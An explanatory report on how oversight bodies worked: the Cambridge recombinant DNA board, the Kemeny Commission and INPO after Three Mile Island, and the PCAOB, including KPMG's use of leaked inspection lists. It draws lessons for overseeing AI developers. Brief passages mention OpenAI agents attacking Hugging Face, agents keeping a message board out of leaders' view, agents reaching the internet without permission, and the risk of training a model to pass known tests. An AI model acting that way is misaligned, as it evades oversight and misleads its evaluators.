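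The board found a hazard that had little to do with molecular biology. Many buildings near Biogen's site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. If the laboratory used the same pipes, its bacteria might end up in people's homes. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer. In June 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but the accident showed that the kind of release residents had asked about could happen.

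In April 1981 the council extended the rules to private firms by eight votes to one and made the firms share the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen accepted this but had objected to a full annual permit review because the city could then close an expensive plant at any time. It got an annual inspection instead. Scheffler found that the company cared more about predictable rules than lenient ones, and it also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, likewise conclude that the strict ordinance unexpectedly helped keep the industry in Cambridge.

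The city's interests were also changing. Cambridge had lost factories and needed tax revenue, and in 1980 Sullivan told the revived Biohazards Committee that its task was "not to obstruct" biotechnology. The head of another company recalled that in 1982 even Vellucci privately promised to support its laboratory, but warned that he would "roast" it in public. A city that has no financial ties to a laboratory when it sets up a board can acquire them later.

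The rules nevertheless became more detailed. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the ordinance, requires yearly permits and allows inspections of laboratories and their records. Permit holders must report a seriously hazardous release within 24 hours and pay for the committee's staff and consultants. Research at the highest containment level is still banned. The committee still exists as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, and about 130 companies hold permits. In 2023 the city's health department ran a public forum that covered risk assessment and included a mock meeting of an institution's safety committee, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *2023 Cambridge Biosafety Forum* (2023). By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

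### Judging the board's success

The best evidence that the board did its job well is that people on both sides of the dispute praised it. Its work impressed both Meselson and Wald, though Wald had wanted the opposite result. Wald said that the members had educated themselves successfully and "exercised sober judgement". His praise counts for more because he had no reason to flatter a board that had just rejected his advice.

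Leber warns against making too much of the episode. He argues that historians, journalists and activists turned Cambridge into a model of public participation, although its ordinance largely followed the NIH guidelines. Krimsky's book *Genetic Alchemy* is one of the main sources for the story, and some reviewers accused him of bias because he had sat on the board. But his verdict was fairly modest. According to Scheffler, Krimsky thought national developments soon overtook local regulation.

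The board's effect on safety is impossible to measure, because the disasters people feared did not happen in Cambridge or anywhere else. The NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time Harvard finished its P3 laboratory, and the university never used the laboratory for P3 experiments. The absence of disasters cannot be credited to the board, but it does not make the board's caution foolish, since nobody in 1976 could have known the outcome.

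The ordinance's drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits. Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or in other states while they waited for their laboratory. Walter Gilbert, another of Biogen's founders, feared that the city's rules would delay him and did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a biological warfare research centre in Britain. The ordinance's benefit, if it had one, was probably that it prevented ordinary laboratory accidents and illnesses, which training and health checks can reduce even when the organisms are not especially dangerous. King wanted stronger rules but still calls the ones the city adopted a step forward for health and safety at work.

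## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: a commission of outsiders and an inspectorate of insiders

Two years after Cambridge's board of residents reported on a danger that nobody had observed, part of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. In response, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission whose members came almost entirely from outside the nuclear industry. The electricity companies set up their own inspectorate and staffed it with people who had run reactors. The commission explained the accident and disbanded within a year, while the inspectorate still visits American nuclear plants.

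### The accident

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed, but a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They took another instrument's reading to mean that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and the commission later judged that the main effect on local people's health was mental stress.

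### A commission with one reactor engineer

Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician who ran Dartmouth College, to chair the commission. Of the twelve members, only Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley, specialised in reactors. Theodore Taylor was a physicist who had designed nuclear weapons, and Paul Marks was a doctor. The others were Governor Bruce Babbitt of Arizona, a sociologist, a journalism teacher, a Washington lawyer, the head of a conservation society, the leader of the steelworkers' union, a former head of Texas Instruments, and Anne Trunk, who lived near the plant.

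The commission had six months to investigate, and Congress gave it the power to subpoena documents and witnesses and to take testimony under oath. Its staff of lawyers and engineers took more than 150 depositions (sworn interviews outside a hearing). By comparison, the three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 had six days at OpenAI and could not compel anyone to speak.

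Pigford's knowledge mattered when officials had to explain a technical mistake. After the accident, hydrogen collected at the top of the damaged reactor. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, feared that oxygen was also building up and that the mixture might explode within days. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, had already concluded that no excess oxygen was forming, but that conclusion never reached Roger Mattson, one of the NRC officials working on the problem.

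That Sunday, Mattson and his colleague Victor Stello were still arguing about the hydrogen bubble minutes before Carter arrived to tour the plant. Stello was right, because the hydrogen in the cooling water was recombining with any free oxygen. When Pigford questioned him at a hearing, Mattson admitted that the NRC could have worked this out from information it already had.

Mattson also described how NRC officials had agreed to keep Monday's press conference vague because they wanted "wiggle room" in case the good news about the bubble turned out to be wrong. Any member of the commission could judge, without technical expertise, whether that was fair to families who were deciding whether to leave their homes.

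### The warnings before the accident

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio. As at Three Mile Island, the operators were misled about the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. The core survived because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before Three Mile Island. The company had not told its customers about these failures or stressed them in its training.

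Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could well uncover the core and damage the fuel. He wanted the company to tell operators when they could safely turn off the emergency pumps. Another department asked whether his instruction might cause a different problem. Nobody settled the question, and by March 1979 the company had still not sent the instruction to its customers.

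The regulator did no better. An NRC official pointed out the risk of this kind of operator error in January 1978, but the NRC did not pass the warning on to the plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his superiors for more than a year about problems at Davis-Besse. He finally took his concerns to two of the five commissioners six days before the accident.

Kemeny's staff obtained the memos and questioned the people who had written and received them. Engineers had already found the danger, so the commission's job was to establish who had known about it and publish the findings. Subpoena power was more useful for this than training in nuclear engineering. Information also failed to reach the right people at OpenAI in 2026, when one team knew about the agents' message board but the leaders who needed that information did not receive it.

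### What the commission recommended

The commission concluded in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough for the accident to have been a minor incident if people had not made mistakes. It did not mainly blame the operators, because they had been poorly trained, their procedures were confusing and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first minutes. The members traced these failings to an attitude shared by the companies and the regulator. After years without a serious accident, both had come to treat the plants as safe enough, and the NRC concentrated on rules about equipment at the expense of the people who ran it.

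This describes capture in the sense of shared assumptions, which outsiders were well placed to notice. But they examined one plant closely, and applied their conclusion to the rest of the industry only "to the extent that" the organisations they studied were typical. A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also blamed management more than hardware, which makes the finding more credible.

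The table lists the main recommendations and what became of them.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Replace the NRC's five commissioners with one administrator who answers to the president | Refused. Carter kept the five but gave the chair more power, especially in emergencies |
| Create an outside committee to watch over reactor safety | Adopted briefly. Carter set one up in 1980 under Babbitt, and it ended in 1981 |
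| Have the industry set and police its own standards of excellence | Adopted, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
| Collect and study reports of incidents at every plant | Adopted by both the NRC and the institute |
| Improve operators' training, with accredited programmes and better simulators | Largely adopted |
| Require an approved emergency plan for the surrounding area | Adopted in 1980 |
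| Put new reactors far from cities where possible | Never became a firm rule, though utilities ordered no new reactors for decades |
| Stock potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine | Resisted for two decades. The NRC began offering tablets to states after 2001 |

The commission did not recommend a halt to new reactors. Several members wanted one, but no version of the proposal won a majority. The U.S. Congress published a hearing record that includes supplemental statements, one by six commissioners and others by individual members, so readers could see where the commissioners disagreed.

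The changes to training and emergency planning survived because the NRC could write them into its rules. Proposals to change the NRC itself were much less successful. The Kemeny Commission had disbanded nearly two years before the outside safety committee closed, so it could not object.

### An inspectorate run by the utilities

The utilities announced their plan for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the summer of 1979, before the Kemeny Commission reported, and opened it in Atlanta that December. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. He appeared at an early briefing with members of INPO's board, including the heads of Northeast Utilities and Southern California Edison, according to a transcript published by the NRC.

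INPO's members elect its board. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the board had 12 chief executives and two presidents of utilities, and the bylaws required at least two directors with recent experience directly supervising a nuclear plant. INPO was independent of each plant but not of the industry, and almost nobody there was an outsider by the definitions used for AI boards.

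An INPO team usually consists of institute staff and engineers borrowed from other utilities. Over about two weeks, they watch operators and maintenance crews and compare what they see with the institute's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. They present their findings to the utility's chief executive. The institute gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the report and the rating confidential.

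The chief executives do see one another's ratings. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the institute's president gathered them once a year and showed them every utility's rating by name. Executives who would have sent a critical report to a deputy could not ignore a low grade in front of the people whose opinion they valued most. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reported that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations was mandatory. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, admitted that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about some of its coal-fired ones.

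INPO has since added continuous monitoring to its visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says the institute collects data ranging from the level of single components to a plant's monthly output. Managers can compare one reactor with its neighbour or with the rest of the industry. If inspectors find a large enough gap, they write it up as an "area for improvement".

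Insurance gives the ratings some financial force. Devanney, a blogger hostile to the NRC, argues that a plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO. Letters from the Peach Bottom case confirm part of this link, showing that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities, required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation of the company's reactors.

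### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant, on the same river as Three Mile Island. In January 1988, INPO's second president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to the company's directors. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's top two executives |
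| December 1985 | INPO finds "unacceptably low" standards and gives the plant a 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut after reports of operators sleeping on duty |
| August 1987 | Pate tells a committee of the company's directors that its recovery plan will not last without changes at headquarters |
| September 1987 | INPO finds many of the same problems and returns the plant to a 5 |
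| January 1988 | Pate writes to the committee, recommending major changes in the company's culture and new managers from outside |

INPO's inspectors understood the trouble early, noting in 1985 that managers seldom watched the work and supervisors were unwilling to correct staff. Yet they raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown. They also did not discover the sleeping operators, presumably because operators behave better while a visiting team is in the control room.

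Six engineers from General Electric exposed the operators. The utility had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside each shift and make it more professional. They reported what they saw to managers, who failed to fix it, and then went to the NRC. In interviews for the utility's internal investigation, one person described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games, rubber-band fights and operators laughing as they threw a quality inspector out of the room.

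The company refused INPO's first request for those interviews in December 1987. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. After a long conversation, the company let one INPO manager read a seven-inch stack of paper at its headquarters. INPO had no subpoena power, but the company needed its good opinion while the plant was shut.

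Pate directed his sharpest criticism at the executives. Philadelphia Electric had removed operators and the plant's manager, but nobody at headquarters seemed to have lost a job. He asked that every director receive his letter, and that the company share it with the insurer, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC. Each of them could hurt the company in a way INPO could not.

Austin wrote in his covering letter of 29 January that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned as president on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that by September Joseph Paquette had replaced the chief executive who had received INPO's warnings since 1984. The company hired a new head of nuclear operations from another utility, and the NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

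Rees reasonably treats the case as a turning point because it showed chief executives that INPO would go over their heads. But INPO's private criticism had failed for three years. The executives left only after a federal shutdown, and within weeks of a letter that took the dispute outside the company. The NRC (1988) also imposed the largest fine it had ever given a utility.

Pate also warned against too much oversight, an argument that designers of AI oversight should take seriously. After the shutdown, Philadelphia Electric planned quality inspectors on every shift, a stronger review board, outside advisers for its directors and more groups to check that the checkers were effective. Pate thought these measures were excessive in combination, because line managers would feel that nobody trusted them and could leave safety to somebody else. He traced the crisis to the General Electric engineers,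 whose presence the operators had resented. But without those engineers the operators might have gone on sleeping, so his example also supports the opposite view.

### The case against secrecy

People living near Peach Bottom did not know in January 1986 that INPO had given the plant its lowest rating. INPO argues that secrecy makes inspections honest, because operators will admit a near miss to an engineer from another plant if they do not expect to read about it in a newspaper, and inspectors can write bluntly if no lawyer will quote them in court.

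Critics answered that residents bear the risk and should be able to see the evidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign founded by Ralph Nader, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. The NRC's own use of the reports also caused concern. Two members of Congress thought INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's work, and at their request GAO (1991), Congress's audit office, reviewed the relationship. The NRC and INPO remain close, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019).

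The secrecy probably made plants more candid with INPO, but it also meant that the public could not distinguish a plant that was improving from one whose executives had argued with the inspectors for three years. Giving plants a private period to make repairs before publishing the findings would have met much of the objection. Philadelphia Electric's period would have ended in 1986.

### Did peer inspection make the plants safer?

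American reactors have improved greatly since 1980. A typical reactor then had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. The radiation dose that workers at an average reactor received between them fell by more than four-fifths over the same period. Reactors also produced much more of the electricity that they could have generated at full power, according to the US Energy Information Administration:

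| Year | Share of maximum output |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 56% |
| 1990 | 66% |
| 2000 | 88% |
| 2010 | 91% |

It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. All the utilities with nuclear plants joined at about the same time, so there are no similar American plants without peer inspection to use as a comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and stationed its own inspectors at every site. Many of the reactors were new in 1980 and would have become more reliable as their staff gained experience. Several poor performers closed in the 1990s, which raised the average without improving any plant.

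Financial incentives are another explanation. Output rose fastest in the 1990s, when many states were opening their electricity markets to competition. Under the older system, regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, so an idle reactor did limited harm to its owner. A company that sells power at market prices loses revenue every day that its reactor is shut.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman tested whether this change came at the expense of safety. Regulated utilities had sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. She compared these reactors, before and after the sales, with reactors that had not been sold. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. All the reactors belonged to INPO throughout, so ownership and incentives must have had effects of their own. However, her measures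 cover fairly common events, such as unplanned shutdowns, and cannot directly show the risk of a meltdown.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years while inspectors from both INPO and the NRC visited the plant. A plant can run smoothly and score well on the usual indicators while a rare and much larger danger develops.

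Still, INPO probably deserves some of the credit. It spread lessons from one plant to the next, which Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had failed to do in 1978, and it made chief executives pay attention to reactors.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

Rees took his title from a belief common in the industry, that an accident at any reactor could bring down every company that owned one. The Price-Anderson Act reinforced this belief by requiring the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if damage from an accident exceeds a plant's own insurance. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact", but in 1979 each reactor's contribution was capped at $5 million, which a utility could easily afford. Utilities had more to fear from the public and the NRC, which could have closed similar reactors across the country.

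AI developers share this fate only weakly. No law makes Anthropic pay for an attack by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing three days after California sued OpenAI. A worse accident might turn the public against every developer, but a company can also hope to gain customers from a rival's disgrace.

INPO also had a regulator behind it. Pate could not close Peach Bottom, and the company gave way while the NRC was keeping the plant shut. No American AI developer needs a federal licence to run a model, so an inspector could not report a stubborn company to anyone able to stop its work the same day. Courts and state attorneys general can act, but usually more slowly and after the harm. An insurer that demanded inspection reports, as the nuclear insurer did, could supply some of the missing pressure without a new law.

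In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies, so a Pennsylvania utility could let an Ohio utility's engineers study its plant without the risk of losing customers to them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and neither is likely to let the other's engineers read its training records. The standards body that AI companies are planning will face the same difficulty. An independent group such as METR can work at both companies, though it has far fewer people than a whole industry could lend.

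Even in nuclear power, INPO membership now looks less secure. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that several startups planning new reactors were balking at joining. The startups compete with each other more directly than the old utilities did, and a young company may see a large inspectorate run by established firms as a cost or even a threat. AI developers resemble these startups more than they resemble the utilities of 1979.

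Measurement is the remaining difficulty. Reactors do much the same thing every day for decades, so inspectors can count shutdowns, leaks and radiation doses and compare one plant with another. AI developers replace their models within months, and they have no agreed measure of whether a model would turn against its users. They could still count simpler things, such as how many internal tests ran without monitors, how often an agent reached the internet without permission, and how long staff took to stop it. If developers used the same definitions and shared the results with one another, their executives could compare themselves with rivals, as INPO's members do.

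## The US audit regulator, where the law limits the number of accountants

American audit firms, which check companies' published accounts on behalf of investors, once inspected one another, much as nuclear utilities still do through INPO. After the Enron scandal of 2001, Congress ended this arrangement and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). By law, exactly two of the board's five members must be accountants, but the board directs a staff of inspectors who are mostly former auditors.

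### How the profession checked itself

Enron, an energy trading company, hid large debts in partnerships that it controlled and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so a partner who refused to sign the accounts risked losing both fees.

Audit firms with public companies as clients had another firm review their work every three years. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) explains that the profession paid for these peer reviews. Weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte published a clean peer review of Andersen.

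A separate Public Oversight Board, which the profession had created in 1977, oversaw the reviews. Its last members included Charles Bowsher, who had run Congress's audit office; a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market; and the head of a large pension fund. They had experience and standing, but the board depended on the accountants' professional association for funding. In 2000 the association refused to pay for a review of whether the large firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. In January 2002 the SEC and the association proposed a new system without consulting the board, and its members voted unanimously to disband.

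Outsiders were already overseeing the audit profession when Enron collapsed. They could not fine a firm or stop it from working, and the profession controlled their budget. A new board with the same weaknesses would probably have failed too, whoever its members were.

Audit firms also had less reason than nuclear operators to inspect each other strictly, because a competitor's failure could bring them clients, as Andersen's collapse did in 2002. Still, *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms gained clients after clean peer reviews and lost them after critical ones, so companies must have learned something from the reviews.

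### Two accountants, no more and no fewer

The Senate Banking Committee held ten hearings in early 2002. According to its report, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (Senate Banking Committee, 2002), 20 witnesses wanted a strong board. Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, told the senators that boards drawn from the industry, or from both the industry and the public, had mostly been unsatisfactory. Shaun O'Malley, a former head of the audit firm Price Waterhouse, called the profession's system "extensive, Byzantine, and insufficient" and said that the public had too small a part in it.

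In July 2002 the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which sets these rules for the board:

- Two of the five members, "and only 2", must be or have been certified public accountants.
- If one of the two is the chair, that person must not have practised as an accountant for at least five years before joining.
- Every member must understand what companies have to tell investors and what auditors have to do about it.
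- Members work full-time and may have no other job. They may take no money from an audit firm except a fixed retirement payment.
- The SEC appoints them, after consulting the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, for staggered terms of five years. Nobody may serve more than two terms.

The committee wanted the board to be both independent and professional. Fixing the number of accountants at two prevents them from forming a majority while ensuring that some members can question the staff as colleagues. The draft would only have permitted two accountants, but Senator Mike Enzi, himself an accountant, asked the committee to require them. The committee did not explain why it chose two instead of one or none.

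The rule limits members by qualification, which is an imperfect guide to loyalty. A lawyer who spent a career defending audit firms could take one of the other three seats, while an accounting professor with an old licence who criticises those firms would take one of the two accountants' seats. The five-year gap applies only to the chair. The other accountant could come straight from a large firm, and either could draw a pension from one. A fixed pension does not rise with the firm's profits, but a retired partner may still depend on the firm's survival to keep receiving it.

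Congress was less strict about where board members and staff could work after they left. According to the Senate committee, its bill would have barred former board members from working for a registered audit firm for a year. The final Act only bars them from practising before the board for that year, and requires the board to set a period of up to a year for former staff. Congress recognised the danger of auditors moving to their clients, and the same Act bans a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. But it left inspectors much freer to move to the firms they had inspected.

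### Inspections, reports and fines

An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company in the United States. To register, it must agree to hand over documents and make its staff available for questioning. The Senate committee called registration the "linchpin" of the board's authority, because a firm that loses its registration can no longer audit public companies. Neither METR nor any other assessor of AI developers can make a comparable threat when a company refuses to answer.

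Every year, the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers (the auditors' record of what they checked) and interview the people who did the work. They also examine how the firm trains, supervises and promotes its staff. The firm can reply to a draft of the report, and the board attaches the reply to the final version.

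The board publishes the first part of the report, which describes faulty audits without naming the clients. The second part, which criticises the firm's quality controls, stays private for 12 months. If the firm fixes a problem to the board's satisfaction in that time, the board never publishes that criticism. The SEC receives the whole report. Firms therefore have a reason to fix problems, and the public eventually learns which firms did not. INPO's confidential reports have no such deadline.

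For a serious breach, the board can suspend or ban a firm or an individual. For each violation, the Act originally allowed fines of up to $2 million for a firm and $100,000 for an individual. If the conduct was intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent, the limits rose to $15 million and $750,000. Disciplinary hearings are private unless the board finds good cause to open them and the parties consent. A sanction is normally put on hold while the SEC reviews it, and the SEC can reduce, cancel or increase it.

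Most of the board's money comes from a levy on public companies in proportion to their stock market value. Neither the companies nor their auditors can withhold the money after a harsh report. Fines pay for accounting scholarships, so the board does not increase its own budget by punishing firms. The SEC must approve the budget each year.

The Senate committee wanted to stop audit firms from inspecting each other, but it still wanted inspectors who understood auditing. It called for a "strong, well-trained, and experienced staff" on salaries that could compete with those of private employers. The board recruits most of its inspectors from audit firms because the work requires auditing skills. For example, if a bank estimates that 2% of its loans will never be repaid, the auditor has to test that estimate, and the inspector has to judge whether the test was good enough. A former central banker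 on the board might ask sensible questions about the inspector's conclusion, but could not do the inspector's job.

The board itself decides what auditors must do, how inspectors should use their time and when to punish a firm. These decisions require technical knowledge, and practising accountants advise on them through expert groups. But they also involve choices about how much investors should pay for more reliable accounts, and accountants have no special authority on that question. Cambridge's residents and scientists divided the work in much the same way.

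The staff can still shape what the members see. Three non-accountants who receive a summary of 50 inspections cannot easily tell whether the inspectors were too forgiving. The two accountants can help, though they come from the same profession. The board has had critics from early on, including the journalist David Hilzenrath. In a 2010 article quoted by Gipper and colleagues, he likened it to the old system and called it "slow to act, veiled in secrecy and weak".

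### Did inspection improve audits?

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once the board began inspecting auditors. They looked at what happened to a company's share price when it announced its yearly profit. First they measured the surprise, which is the difference between the actual profit per share and the middle forecast among stock analysts. Then they measured how far the share price moved over three days, after allowing for movements in the market. The relationship is roughly:

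price movement = *a* + *b* × surprise

The number *b* is the *earnings response coefficient*. It is smaller when investors suspect that a company has manipulated its profit, because they then react less to a good or bad figure.

Gipper and colleagues based their comparisons on the timing of the board's first inspections. The board carried out limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003 and full inspections of all large firms in 2004. The researchers compared American companies that had large auditors with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the board had not yet begun to inspect. The board spread the first inspections of small firms over three years, so the researchers could also compare American companies whose small auditors had been inspected with those whose small auditors had not yet been inspected.

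After inspections began, *b* rose by almost 20% for companies with large auditors, relative to the foreign companies. A surprise that had previously moved a share price by 1% would now move it by nearly 1.2%. The increase became statistically significant after the board released its first reports and grew after the full inspections. Companies with small auditors showed a similar pattern. In both groups, the change was mainly among profitable companies. The researchers had expected this because investors react little to losses they think are temporary.

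Other changes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made at about the same time could have produced the same result. But the effect was stronger among companies that were exempt from the Act's new audits of internal controls (the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts). It was also not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors on their own. The comparison among small auditors is particularly useful because few other parts of the Act took effect on the same schedule.

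This is good evidence that inspection made accounts more believable, but less direct evidence that it made them more accurate, because investors might have trusted the new regulator too much. Gipper and colleagues did not weigh the benefit against drawbacks such as extra work for auditors and higher fees for companies. Two of the three disclose past ties to the PCAOB, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser, although the board did not fund the study.

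Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences appeared both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that did not. The governments had not refused at random, so the countries may have differed in other ways that affected audits.

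Inspection may also help companies outside the board's responsibility. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. The audits of the companies not listed there improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the prospect of an inspection could explain. This suggests that audit firms changed their general practices, not only the audits an inspector might read.

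DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that auditing also improved because weak firms left. More than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients stopped auditing public companies after the Act. On average, these firms had worse reviews than those that stayed and were more likely to have avoided the new inspections. Their former clients then received more warnings about possible failure from their next auditors, a sign of stricter auditing. Higher standards had reduced the number of American medical schools in a similar way. Some of the 600 auditors may have left because of the Act's other costs. A small company that loses a cheap auditor also has to pay more.

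A later study, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017), concluded that inspections also led the remaining auditors to correct faults in their audits of clients' internal controls. DeFond and Lennox give two reasons why inspections might not have had this effect. The board does not choose audits at random, so the faults it finds may be unusual, and fixing them might do little for the rest of a firm's work. Firms also have reasons to resist, because better testing costs more and produces more bad news for clients, who may then hire another auditor.

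All these studies measure the effects of inspection or of the new system as a whole, and none isolates the effect of limiting the number of accountants. Congress introduced the limit at the same time as independent funding, compulsory registration, more frequent inspections and stronger penalties. Every firm came under the same board, so there was no similar board with four accountants, or none, to compare it with. The evidence shows that this kind of board can improve a profession's work, but not whether a board with an accountant majority and the same powers would have done worse.

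### KPMG and the secret list

Choosing inspectors from the profession has a drawback, as events at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, showed. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) sets out the facts, which the firm admitted. When the PCAOB inspected 50 of KPMG's audits in 2013, it found faults in 23 of them (46%), up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, who had helped to inspect its audits for the PCAOB.

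Before Sweet left the board in April 2015, he copied confidential files to a hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. He started at KPMG in May, and at lunch on his first day his new colleagues asked about the board's plans. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days another partner, Thomas Whittle, had the complete list and forwarded it to Middendorf, adding, "Obviously, very sensitive. We will not be broadcasting this."

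At that point the board had told KPMG about fewer than half of the audits on the list. The information did limited damage in 2015, because the firm had already locked the working papers against editing for all but two of the audits. But Whittle told Sweet to explain to some partners why the board had chosen their audits, which would help them prepare their answers. KPMG also passed the selection criteria to a consultant it had hired to predict which audits the board would choose the next year. In August the firm hired a second PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, after Sweet recommended her.

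In 2016 KPMG obtained the new list of audits chosen for inspection. Staff reviewed those audits again and revised some of the working papers after the firm had signed the accounts. Its inspection results improved substantially. In early 2017 the group obtained the list again, but other employees found out and told the firm's leaders before anyone could change the files.

Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges in January 2018 against people including three former PCAOB employees, according to ThinkAdvisor's *KPMG to Pay $50 Million to SEC for Using Stolen Watchdog Data* (2019). The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics. The penalty also covered a separate scandal in which KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams, so it does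 not measure the harm from the leak alone. The 2016 inspection is a better measure, because its published results made the audits of one of the four largest firms look better than they were and the board did not discover this itself.

The PCAOB would have been less exposed to leaks if it had hired no auditors. KPMG wanted people who knew both how to audit and how the board judged audits, and it had good jobs to offer them. It would have had much less use for a retired judge. But inspectors without audit experience would have missed many of the faults that worried KPMG. The PCAOB could reduce the risk while still hiring auditors by letting fewer people see the list of planned inspections, collecting copies of the working papers as soon as an audit ends, and making inspectors wait longer before they join a firm they have inspected. A longer wait might deter some good auditors from becoming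 inspectors, so the board would have to pay them more.

AI developers could misuse the same kind of information. A company that knew which dangerous abilities an assessor would test could train its model to do well on those tests without addressing other dangerous abilities.

### The board since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. Supporters thought the two bodies duplicated each other's work, while opponents feared losing the inspectors' experience in the move. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, ruled that the proposal did not belong in the bill, and senators dropped it.

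The SEC could change the board without a new law. The Act had allowed it to remove members only for serious misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court struck down that limit in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), so the SEC can now remove members whenever it chooses. Erica Williams, the chair, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm EY, to replace her, and appointed three other new members. One of them, Kyle Hauptman, former head of the federal credit union regulator, took office in August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*).

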